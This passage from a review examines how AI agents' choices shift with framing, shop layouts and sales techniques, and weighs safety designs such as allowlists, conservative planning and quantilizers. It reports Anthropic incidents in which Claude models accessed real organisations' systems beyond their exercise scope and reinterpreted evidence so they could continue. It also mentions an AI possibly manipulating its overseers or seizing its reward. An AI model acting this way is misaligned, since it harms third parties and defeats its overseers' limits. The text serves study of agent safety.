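Averaged over the three types of rewording, VALIGN lowered the share of changed decisions from 28.6 to 13.2 percent in Llama, from 21.9 to 18.2 percent in Mistral and from 32.3 to 21.1 percent in Qwen. Removing the sensitive directions was essential. Without that step, Llama changed 45.6 percent of its decisions after rewording for time, compared with 30.2 percent when no remedy was used.

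Simpler remedies made the models less stable. Telling the models to evaluate the options objectively raised the overall share of changed decisions to between 50 and 54 percent, and asking them to reason before answering also raised it. With two options, unrelated answers would differ about half the time, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' decisions in general rather than made them more sensitive to framing. A model can also keep its decisions stable by ignoring the description altogether, so a test of any remedy should include cases in which a relevant fact changes, and check that the decision changes with it.

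Restating the information in a standard form may also help. According to Chandramouli and Gernand, Zhang and colleagues found that seven models changed their type of recommendation in about a third of matched sets of high-stakes questions, depending on whether the same probability appeared as a gain or a loss. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and converting the probabilities to a standard form reduced them. A booking program could do the same by giving both figures for every train, such as "90 percent on time, 10 percent late".

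Evidence about training is less direct. Ge and colleagues found that versions of open models trained for mathematical reasoning were more consistent than the versions they were compared with. In the Olmo 3 family, the difference may come from an early stage of learning from worked examples, since the later stages had no systematic effect. This training aimed to improve reasoning, not specifically to reduce framing effects. Developers could also target framing directly by training on pairs of equivalent descriptions and penalising any change in the choice, much as Buchanan and Foster did with irrelevant portfolios. They would first have to check that the descriptions are equivalent, or the model might learn to ignore differences that matter to the user, such as whether a ticket is refundable.

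## Shopping simulations and incidents outside the laboratory

Most of the experiments on wording give a model one question and a fixed list of answers. A shopping agent instead has to find its options by opening pages, and the shop decides which products appear, in what order and with what labels. Researchers have built mock shops where they can change these one at a time and see what agents buy.

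### Ratings, prices and badges

In the main experiment of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, each agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to put one product in the cart. The researchers tested 17 models on 50 pairs of similar products. They randomised the order and added a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" to one page or to neither. Thirty people faced the same choices. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points.

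| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Added sentence | Lower price, ratings equal | Added sentence, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 75.5 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 83.3 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 75.1 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 20.4 | 55.9 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | – | – |

Most of these models seem to choose by rating first, then by price if the ratings are equal, and by the added sentence if nothing else separates the products. This is not obviously a fault, since the agents knew nothing about the user's tastes and some of the sentences changed the deal, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" or a warning that the product could not be returned. It is harder to defend that a small gap in price or rating was often enough to sway an agent, while a much larger gap had little more effect. An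 agent that treats a €1 saving much like a €50 saving will make poor trade-offs between price and quality.

User preferences stated in the prompt strongly affected the agents' choices. Agents told that the user distrusted experts were almost unaffected by an expert recommendation on the page, while those told that the user valued experts highly followed it nearly every time and largely ignored price and rating.

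In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) used a longer menu of eight products in two rows of four. They made 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. In each version they shuffled the positions and randomly varied the prices, ratings, review counts and badges. The table shows what their estimates imply for a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time.

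| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The researchers assigned the badges at random, so they carried no information about the products. The agents had no way to detect this. In a real shop, such a badge may reflect good sales, few returns or the shop's profit margin.

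The same agents sometimes failed to choose a product that was clearly better. When one of several otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 did not choose it in 28.7 percent of trials. When one was slightly cheaper instead, GPT-4.1 did not choose it in about 9 percent of trials.

Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI agent rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, with instructions not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying agent. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but the most successful one added 23.6 points.

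### Position on the page and order of arrival

All three models in the eight-product shop favored the top row, but they differed in which columns they favored. The next table applies the researchers' estimates to eight identical products. An agent with no position preference would choose each product 12.5 percent of the time.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
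| Top row, first | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Bottom row, last | 5% | 4% | 12% |

Telling the agents to ignore position hardly reduced their preference for certain positions. The preference also remained when the agents received a plain ranked list instead of a picture of the page, so page layout cannot be the whole explanation. It did change between versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a preview version favouring the bottom row and the official release favouring the top.

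These percentages come from a conditional logit, which assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, so they may not hold for pages with more or fewer products.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, put agents on both sides of the market. In this simulation, built at Microsoft, a customer's agent searches for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchanges messages with the agents of several businesses, receives offers and pays for one. The customer's utility is

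U = V × F − P

where V is what a suitable purchase is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. If a suitable meal is worth $40, buying one for $18 gives a utility of 22, and buying an unsuitable one for $18 gives −18.

When three identical businesses appeared in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, whatever order they were listed in. The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Across all the models, agents accepted the first offer in 60 to 100 percent of cases. Even in the test where it compared offers most, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time, and considered only that one because they paid before the others had arrived.

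Accepting the first of several equal offers does not harm the customer. The evidence of harm comes from a test in which the businesses differed and the researchers lengthened the list of search results from 3 to 100. The customers' total utility fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. A longer list cannot make the outcome worse if the agent compares every option correctly and without effort, but most of these agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list led the agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers were then among the first to arrive.

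### What a cue is worth in money

A badge that doubles a product's chances and a position that triples them are hard to compare with anything a buyer cares about. Allouah and colleagues therefore calculated how much more a seller could charge for a product with the badge without losing sales. In their model, utility falls with the logarithm of the price, so the extra charge, as a share of the price, is

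h = exp(b / c) − 1

where b is the weight the agent gives to the badge and c is the weight it gives to the logarithm of the price. For Claude Sonnet 4 and the "Overall Pick" badge, b is 1.060 and c is 1.623, so h is 0.92. The seller could charge 92 percent more. The figure is 65 percent for GPT-4.1 and 138 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment varied prices only moderately, so such large increases probably stretch the model beyond the data behind it.

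Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the amount directly, by raising the price until the agent changed its mind. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one. They then made that product more expensive in steps of up to 26 percent. The sentence's *price-equivalent* is the smallest premium at which the model chooses the product no more than half the time:

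PE = min { g : S(g) ≤ ½ }

where S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the sentence when it costs a fraction g more. Each product carried the sentence equally often and came first equally often.

Take two pairs of headphones at $130, one of them with the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." At equal prices, GPT-4o recommended the product with this sentence in all 144 trials. Suppose its share falls to 54 percent at a premium of 12 percent and to 27 percent at a premium of 18 percent (invented figures). A straight line between these two points reaches 50 percent at

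12 + 6 × (54 − 50) / (54 − 27) ≈ 12.9 percent

The researchers' result was also 12.9 percent, which is about $17 on a $130 product. The table compares it with three other sentences.

| Sentence | GPT-4o's choice rate at equal prices | Price-equivalent | On a $130 product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" | 100% | 12.9% | $17 |
| A neutral fact | about 100% | 2.0% | $3 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | $2 |
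| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 72% | 22.3% | $29 |

The choice rates alone make the first two sentences look equally strong and the last look weakest. The neutral fact and the warning about stock only break ties, and GPT-4o ignores them to save two or three dollars.

In the last row, the other product was labeled "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which describes the same rate of returns, so the $29 premium is a framing effect. A premium for the best-seller claim is easier to defend, because 10,000 customers are some evidence of quality. GPT-4o also distinguished relevant claims from irrelevant ones. A recommendation by "audio experts" was worth 1.9 percent on a coffee machine, compared with 21.6 percent for a recommendation by suitable experts.

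The effect of the same sentences, measured in price, varied widely among other models. The contrast between keeping and returning was worth nothing to Llama 3.3 (70B) or to Jev, the decision model from the tests with added options, and 1.6 percent to GPT-4o mini. Some of the differences reflect how sensitive a model is to price. When one of two identical products cost 10 percent more, Amazon's Nova Micro chose it 44 percent of the time. Nova Micro still preferred the best-seller at more than double the price, which reflects its insensitivity to price more than the effect of the sentence.

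The percentages are rough. For the best-seller claim, the results ranged from 10 percent to more than 26 percent across the six pairs of headphones. The models, most of which are now old, also had to choose one of two products without searching or reading reviews.

### Newer models in larger shops

The best evidence for 2026 models comes from Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*. They built nine mock marketplaces, including a general shop, a food-delivery service and a site for short-term rentals. Each request listed exact requirements and preferences, such as the lightest laptop under $1,000, and exactly one product met them best. The agents did each task on a neutral version of the site and on a version that used eight common sales techniques, including paid placement, favourable ranking, extra costs that appear late, preselected add-ons and claims of scarcity. Both versions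 had the same products at the same prices, and the agent could find every relevant fact before paying.

Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6 percent of runs on the neutral sites and 17.3 percent on the others. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol on its low reasoning setting, fell from 91 to 53.8 percent. The researchers also tried each technique alone on this model in the general shop, where it made no mistakes when the site was neutral.

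| Technique used alone | Best product bought |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Paid placement | 63.3% |
| Favourable ranking | 75.0% |
| Extra costs shown late | 83.3% |
| Any one of the other five | 90.0% to 98.3% |
| All eight together | 51.7% |

Position therefore still matters a great deal, while badges, discounts and claims of scarcity have much less effect by themselves. Newer models may be harder to sway with such claims. But these requests also specified exactly what the user wanted, so an agent had less reason to rely on a badge.

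Paid placement can increase a product's sales even though "Sponsored" labels reduced them in the eight-product shop, because a label loses a product a few sales at a given position, while a better position brings in many more. Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterwards, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Being noticed explains only a little of this increase, so the slot must also have affected how the agents compared the product with others.

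More reasoning helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which at its high setting bought the best product in 90 percent of runs in the general shop with all eight techniques in use. When given a larger catalogue of 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, it still succeeded in 90 percent of runs on a neutral site, but it failed in all 50 runs with the sales techniques in use. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the basic requirements, although the best one was on a later page. Stopping early would have been sensible if the first page were a fair sample of the rest, but the seller had chosen which products appeared there.

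The order in which a user lists preferences can also change what the agent buys. In another test on the large catalogue, the request named two preferences, such as low weight and long battery life, without ranking them. The agent bought whichever product it had inspected was best on the first-named preference in 45 of 50 runs. When the researchers reversed the order, it bought the one that was best on the other preference, which now came first, in 41 of 50.

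Li and colleagues tested a remedy, a program that makes the agent write down the user's requirements before it starts and gives it a tool for checking, before it pays, whether its search was complete and whether any missing fact could change the result. The program raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the large shop from 0 to 80 percent. With similar advice in the prompt instead, the agent's success rate was only 13.3 percent, although it took nearly as many steps. Most of the gain came from the checking tool, which raised the rate to 66.7 percent without the written requirements.

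These sites were a deliberate stress test in which the techniques always favoured products other than the best one, whereas a real shop will sometimes promote what the buyer needs. The drop from 78.6 to 17.3 percent shows how much presentation can matter, but it is not an estimate of how often agents fail on real sites.

### Assistants in public use

There is little evidence of how menus affect agents that spend real money. The closest is an audit of live assistants by Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. They put 117 product questions from real users to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above some search results), asking each question three times. They measured agreement between two answers by dividing the number of products in both by the number in at least one. For example, two lists of six products that share two score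 2/10, or 0.2.

Repeated answers to the same question scored 0.18 on average for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews. These figures are somewhat too low, because "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" counted as different products. Even so, a shopper who asks ChatGPT twice will often get two rather different lists of products, and can't tell this from the wording of an answer. ChatGPT stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79 percent of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7 percent for Gemini and 2 percent for AI Overviews.

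The audit also suggests caution about the simulations, which were mostly run through developer interfaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the public website and the developer interface moments apart. On average, the two versions of ChatGPT shared only 12 percent of their source websites, and the two versions of Gemini shared 14.8 percent. The underlying models may have differed too, but in either case results from one version may not apply to the other.

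Other field data cover people who ask an assistant and then shop for themselves. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* uses a year of records from 973 online shops, up to July 2025. Such records miss much of an assistant's influence. *Straight to the Product* (2026) examined visits shoppers made to a product soon after an AI answer named it, and 89 percent of those visits showed no sign of the assistant's link. Many of the shoppers had searched for the product or gone straight to the store. The study did not record purchases.

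Amazon says that shoppers who use its assistant Rufus are 60 percent more likely to finish a purchase, according to Modern Retail's *The Marketplace Boom* (2025). But people who are ready to buy may also be more likely to ask for help. OpenAI says that its shopping tool ranks products mainly by relevance and takes no payment for placement, but outsiders would need its records to check this. In May 2026, Amazon replaced Rufus with an assistant that answers in the main search bar by default, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Amazon therefore controls both how products are arranged and the assistant that gives advice about them, and shoppers no longer have to ask for that assistant.

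The simulations leave out several things that matter in real shops. Sellers and platforms do not adjust to the agents over time, and the user isn't there to answer a question or return a bad purchase. Most of the experiments also require the agent to buy something, so it cannot report back without buying. Agents may seldom take that option even when they have it. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated customers shopping with Rufus were free to leave without buying in some tasks, but they put a product in the cart in 76 of the 80 sessions for those tasks. Agents and people chose exactly the same product in only 1.3 percent of cases, though in a shop as large as Amazon two people might not agree much more often.

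### When more is possible than the agent was told

Agents in the shopping simulations overlooked options that were open to them, but agents in a series of security tests could use the internet, which the designers believed was impossible. Anthropic described four such incidents in September 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Claude models were doing exercises that required them to find secret information on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a configuration error, they did have it, and in seven runs they gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

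The statement "You have no internet access" describes which actions are feasible but doesn't forbid any. None of the prompts stated which systems belonged to the exercise or where the model was allowed to look. Such a rule may have seemed unnecessary while everyone believed the real systems were out of reach, but once the description was false, nothing else in the prompt excluded them. Unlike the monkey's planner, which could use only the actions in its description, a language model with general-purpose tools can try other actions and discover which ones work.

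In July, Anthropic explained the first three incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models apparently mistook real targets for part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew much of that explanation. The models had considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, and Anthropic now thinks they interpreted that evidence in ways that let them continue the task.

The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's, so it treated a feasible option as a permitted one. When researchers re-ran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Stating the permitted options more clearly would probably have helped this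 model.

It would have had less effect on Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Stronger hints that these were real made it more willing to admit possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped once it realised the systems were real, but it continued in most re-runs from earlier points.

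In the fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Its situation resembled choosing from a menu without "buy nothing and report back", except that its feasible set included an action much more harmful than buying a bad ticket.

Anthropic later built simulated exercises modelled on these incidents, including one that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs of the replicated exercise, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly in roughly 30 percent. The newer models always wrote that the environment was simulated before they did anything harmful. This time they were right, so the rates may differ on real systems.

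## Arguments for and against restricting an agent to task-relevant options

Anthropic never specified in its prompts which computers were part of the exercise, and the models' tools could reach many computers outside it. One way to prevent such incidents is to restrict an agent to actions that belong to its task. The booking agent would look up journeys, compare fares and buy a ticket, but would never consider cancelling the traveller's hotel.

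This approach restricts the search itself rather than only checking the resulting plan. Arbital's *Limited AGI*, an entry on a reference site about AI safety, sums this up as "don't run the search". If an agent ranks every feasible action and a filter removes the bad ones, the filter has to catch every harmful plan that a capable search can find. An agent that doesn't look for such plans depends less on the filter.

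It also helps if the task has an end. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* recommends tasks that an agent can finish with limited effort and resources. "Get her to Berlin by six" is such a task, whereas an agent told to make her travel as pleasant as possible could always do more.

A designer can restrict the search in several ways:

| Method | Example for the booking agent |
|---|---|
| Ban listed actions | It may do anything except cancel hotels or buy tickets above €150 |
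| Allow only listed actions | It may search timetables, buy one ticket and write to the traveller |
| Favour familiar plans | It prefers the kinds of bookings that human travel agents make |
| Limit knowledge outside the task | It learns about trains and fares but not about how to manipulate people |

### Bans and close substitutes

If the designer forgets to ban a harmful action, the agent can still take it, whereas an agent whose allowlist omits a useful action may fail at its task, like the monkey without a schema for pushing. The user will usually notice an omission from an allowlist sooner than a missing ban.

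Even a ban that works as written may achieve little. Suppose the employer bans tickets above €150, and the only journey that arrives on time costs €170. The agent could buy one ticket to Hanover for €90 and another from Hanover to Berlin for €80. Neither breaks the rule, and the employer still pays €170. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that when a designer blocks an agent's preferred plan, the next-best plan is often a very similar one just outside the ban.

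The entry imagines an AI system whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for any outcome in which it does. It switches to cocaine. They penalise a whole list of drugs, and it plans to invent a new one. They penalise forcing any drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do the job, and later to pay humans to do it. In symbols, each repair changes the goal from U to

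U′ = U + P

where P is the penalty. The penalty lowers the score of one group of plans, but U still rewards whatever made those plans attractive, so the search moves to the closest plan that P misses.

Douglas Lenat reported a case from the early 1980s, when his program Eurisko was designing fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships behind the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's designs used warships as the tenders, and these then traded places with damaged ships from the front. The organisers changed the rules to slow such exchanges, but according to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not make the fleet less agile.

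Arbital argues that the problem will recur under three conditions:

- The agent selects plans by their results, or by some other test that a similar plan would also pass.
- The situation is too complicated for the designer to check all the similar plans. In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the centre square can verify that none of the other eight is equivalent to it.
- The designer can't state exactly what counts as a good result. Chess is complicated, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching its idea of a good position.

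An agent with a browser, a payment card and access to email meets the second condition, but a booking agent that can only pick one of twelve journeys does not.

Arbital concludes that AI systems should choose from a set of approved strategies rather than from all strategies except some banned ones. How much this helps depends on how specific the approved actions are. "Send an e-mail" looks harmless on an allowlist, but the agent could e-mail a hotel to cancel a booking.

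Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment on the entry that maximising a goal with improvised penalties looks "totally doomed", but he concluded from this that sensible developers won't build systems that way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that he expects other designs to end up searching a large space for a maximum too.

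Stuart Armstrong, another researcher, suggested having the agent learn from the patches. Suppose a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owner tells it not to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and, after the next ban, a red one. The robot could work out what the bans have in common and stop breaking vases. It has to generalise even to follow the first ban, which covers white vases in every room and every kind of light. Armstrong hoped that a system could infer quite different restrictions from enough examples, but asked whether it might instead learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

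Current language models can often guess the purpose of a rule, which makes Armstrong's suggestion more practical than it once was. But the agent must also act on that guess. In Anthropic's re-runs, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes went ahead even after admitting that doing so might cause harm.

### Familiar plans

Yudkowsky's proposal for *conservative planning* also relies on learning from examples, but the examples show what is acceptable. A conservative system looks for a fairly simple rule that fits the examples and admits as little else as possible. Suppose a system is told that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category. "Odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it includes numbers very unlike the examples, such as −1 or 9⁹⁹⁹. "Prime numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower. "Only these four numbers" is narrower still, but it would exclude every new case.

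He applies this to making a burrito that is safe to eat. The designer shows the system five good burritos and five other things as bad examples. If none of the bad examples is a poisoned burrito, the simplest rule for telling the two groups apart may accept one. Adding a burrito containing botulinum toxin to the bad examples may not teach the system to avoid ricin. A narrow rule could exclude both poisons even if the designer thought of neither, because none of the five good burritos contained poison.

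A conservative planner would also prefer familiar methods. It would buy ingredients and cook them, even if it could build a machine that assembled burritos from molecules. If an unusual step seemed much better, the planner could ask the user to check it.

Familiar methods can still be harmful. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a system has the goal of making people smile. A conservative planner might avoid inventing a stronger drug than heroin but still give people heroin, because it already exists. A powerful search might also find dangerous plans that technically count as conservative.

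Christiano (2016) doubted that the idea needs a special method. If the designers have a reliable process for judging burritos, a system that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" will use it anyway, because doing so earns the most reward. Yudkowsky asked whether the system might seize control of the reward or use a poison unknown to the judge's builders. Christiano answered that the judge could be more powerful than the cook. If it examines only 1 percent of burritos, it can use 50 times as much computation on each one as the cook did, and the checks will increase total computation by only half. He acknowledged that finding a strategy that lets the judge win was probably the biggest open problem for his approach.

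Conservative planning depends on examples that are safe in ways nobody has listed, while Christiano's alternative depends on a judge that the system can't fool. For the booking agent, past bookings would supply the examples, and the traveller could occasionally judge a plan before the agent pays.

### Limiting knowledge or limiting the task

An agent that knows little about people will find it harder to manipulate them. *Censoring out-of-domain representations*, which describes an idea from a 2017 MIRI workshop, proposes removing such knowledge during training. A second neural network, the adversary, tries to extract the unwanted information from the internal representations of the agent's network. Training then adjusts the agent's network to make the adversary fail, which erases the information. To keep the agent competent, training erases only what goes beyond the knowledge of a simple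 model that the designers already consider safe.

A social network could use this method to keep the program that arranges its news feed from learning more about human psychology than the simple model. Another suggested use is an AI engineer that works inside a sealed box and has almost no information about the world outside, including its own hardware.

Commenters on the proposal noted that the adversary needs a precise description of what to look for. Without one, the method is another incomplete ban, and the agent may learn whatever useful knowledge the adversary misses. The commenters suggested erasing all knowledge except what concerns an approved subject. But the designers would have to define that subject with examples, and it is hard to know in advance whether the examples make it too broad or too narrow.

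In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that an AI system's task can be limited without limiting its knowledge. A good translation program needs to know about sport, chemistry, history and human motives, but it only takes in text and returns text. Drexler recommends building AI as a collection of services, each with an objective limited in space, time and scope, and with a penalty for using resources or causing side effects. Improving a system for such an objective makes it narrower, much as a car designed for racing can't carry a busload of passengers.

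Since then, developers have mostly built general models, and the same model may translate, write software and plan a trip. As Arbital anticipated, a general system has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes that someone could set to different levels. The limits on today's agents therefore have to come mainly from their tools and permissions, and this part of Drexler's proposal still applies. For example, a booking agent can't make a payment without a payment tool, however much it knows about payments.

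Drexler also suggests monitoring which services a system uses. A program that organises food production has good reason to call a delivery service, but a request for a service that synthesises neurotoxins should set off an alarm.

### Quantilizers

The methods so far require somebody to say which actions, plans or knowledge are acceptable. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the *quantilizer*, a design that limits the risk from harmful actions even if nobody knows which ones they are. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer starts with a distribution γ over actions that its designers trust, such as the probability that a human would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q*, and selects one of those at random in proportion to γ.

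If *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates the human. If *q* is 0.01, it selects from the top 1 percent of what the human might do. As *q* approaches zero, its choice approaches the best action that the human has any chance of taking.

The guarantee follows from how the quantilizer rescales the probabilities. The actions it keeps have a total probability of *q* under γ, so it divides each one's probability by *q* to make them add up to 1. It gives every other action zero. An action that straddles the cut-off gets only part of its share. For any action *a*, then, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) satisfies

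Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Adding this up over all harmful actions shows that harm becomes at most 1/*q* times likelier. The same holds for the average amount of harm. If c(a) is the cost of action *a*, and no cost is negative, then

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

Suppose a human travel agent has a one-in-a-million chance of paying for a ticket with another customer's card. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so with a probability of at most

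0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. If paying with someone else's card scored highest on the stated goal, an ordinary maximiser would do it every time.

A quantilizer also achieves the highest expected score on the stated goal that this guarantee permits. If no action may have a probability above γ(a)/*q*, the best policy gives the top-scoring action the maximum probability allowed, then does the same for the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is how a quantilizer chooses. A quantilizer is also unlikely to hand the task over to a maximiser, as a satisficer might, provided that humans would rarely do so.

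The protection weakens as *q* falls. At *q* = 0.000001, the bound for the travel agent is 1, which is no protection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) cautions that performance may seem to improve as developers lower *q*, until the system fails, possibly without warning. The paper also asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and notes that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build quantilizers when it creates other agents.

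Risk also adds up over repeated decisions. At one chance in 10,000 per booking, an agent that makes 10,000 bookings may use the wrong card once on average, compared with 0.01 times for the human. The increase can be far larger if the harm depends on a combination of decisions. When *q* is 1/8, two separate choices can each make one part of a harmful pair of actions 8 times more likely, which makes the pair 64 times more likely. A quantilizer that chose both actions together would make the pair at most 8 times more likely.

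In an extreme thought experiment, an AI system buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros and runs the result as a program. If γ gives buying and selling equal chances, the system can make either choice at most twice as likely as it is under γ. But a million such choices could produce the code of a dangerous AI system, which random trading would almost never do. Choosing the whole sequence at once would avoid this, but the number of possible sequences is enormous.

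The bound also limits only harm, without preserving the benefits that may have offset it. Suppose half of a human's ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half do hidden harm of 100, for an average of zero. If the harmful half scores slightly better on the stated goal, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 will choose only from that half and do 100 of harm every time. The bound allows this because average harm has only doubled, from 50 to 100, even though the average benefit has fallen from 50 to zero.

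Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes this condition precise. The guarantee requires an upper limit on how much better the true result can be than the stated goal suggests. Carey then tested quantilizers that learned from human players in three simulations where the stated goal was misleading. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its reward depended on how far it leaned forward, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent leaned until it fell over.

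The quantilizers did better on the true goal than the ordinary agents in all three simulations. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, the strictest quantilizer, with *q* = 0.01, did much better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in a driving task and in video pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the theory did not predict where the method would help most.

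*Explained simply quantilizers* suggests a practical way to approximate a quantilizer. A program samples N plans from a model whose behaviour the designers trust, such as a language model that has learned only to predict text, and picks the best. With N = 100, this resembles *q* = 0.01. It works only if most of the model's plans are safe and at least one in a hundred is good enough. For a task that humans would almost never accomplish, even the top 1 percent of their plans will usually fail.

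### Aiming for a range instead of a maximum

In the SatisfIA project, Jobst Heitzig and others design *aspiration-based* agents, which try to make the expected result equal a target or fall within a range rather than maximise a goal. A satisficer whose goal is at least 14 apples may still gather as many as possible, but an agent whose target is 14 may not.

If the agent's model of the world is correct, it can meet any target between the lowest and highest expected results it could achieve. It finds one action whose expected result, *x*, falls short of the target E and another whose expected result, *y*, exceeds it. It then takes the second action with probability

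p = (E − x) / (y − x)

Suppose the booking agent's target is an 80 percent chance of arriving by six. The Hanover train offers 60 percent and the direct train 90, so the agent meets the target on average by buying the direct ticket with probability *p* = 20/30. No traveller would want her ticket chosen this way if the trains were otherwise alike. A target range makes more sense because if anything between 55 and 95 percent is acceptable, both trains qualify, and the agent can decide by price or by how easily she could change the booking.

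The main attraction of this approach is that many plans may reach a reasonable target, whereas usually only one or a few are best, so the agent can use safety criteria to choose among them. The target alone does not rule out harmful plans. An agent that had to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet the target on average by randomly causing either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect.

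Simple safety criteria may not work as intended either. SatisfIA's researchers considered an agent that had to collect 14 apples in a week and could pick at most six a day. Under one criterion meant to discourage extremes, it picked six apples on each of the first two days. Under another, it did nothing for four days and had to pick six on each of the last two. Neither criterion accounted for actions far enough ahead. The project has proposed criteria that do, but its proven guarantee covers only whether the agent meets its target and doesn't limit harm as the quantilizer's does.

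### What belongs to the task

All these designs are harder to apply when it is unclear which actions are relevant. Reading the traveller's calendar would reveal her lunch meeting in Hanover, though it may look unnecessary for buying a ticket. The best plan might also be outside the task as she described it. If the Berlin meeting could take place by video, she might not need a ticket, but an agent restricted to searching for journeys and buying tickets could not suggest this.

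One solution is to let the agent propose more than it may carry out. It could mention the video call but would need permission to change the meeting. This protects less than not searching for extra options at all, because the agent will think of unwanted plans as well as useful ones and may describe them persuasively.

The agent also needs options to refuse, ask and stop. A filter that kept only actions that advance the task would remove all three, because none of them gets the traveller to Berlin. If the available journeys were all bad, the agent would still have to buy one.

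But questions take up the user's time. In a discussion on the page about task-directed systems, Christiano objects that involving a person in every longer-term decision would quickly become impractical, especially if that person needed advice from other AI systems that also asked for instructions. He suggests an agent that usually predicts the person's answer and only occasionally asks. Yudkowsky replies that predicting human judgements well enough may be much harder than building an agent that keeps side effects small and reports the large ones. A workable compromise is for the booking agent to predict routine answers, such as the user's choice of seat, and ask before doing anything expensive or hard to reverse.

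Doing nothing is often the safest option, and some designs always permit it, but it can cause harm when the agent is partway through a task. If the agent stops after cancelling the traveller's old ticket but before buying a new one, she has no way to get to Berlin. A better stopping rule would require the agent to restore the old booking or tell her immediately that she needs another.

This matters for measuring harm too. One definition of cost that researchers have used with quantilizers is

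c(a) = max{0, V(nothing) − V(a)}

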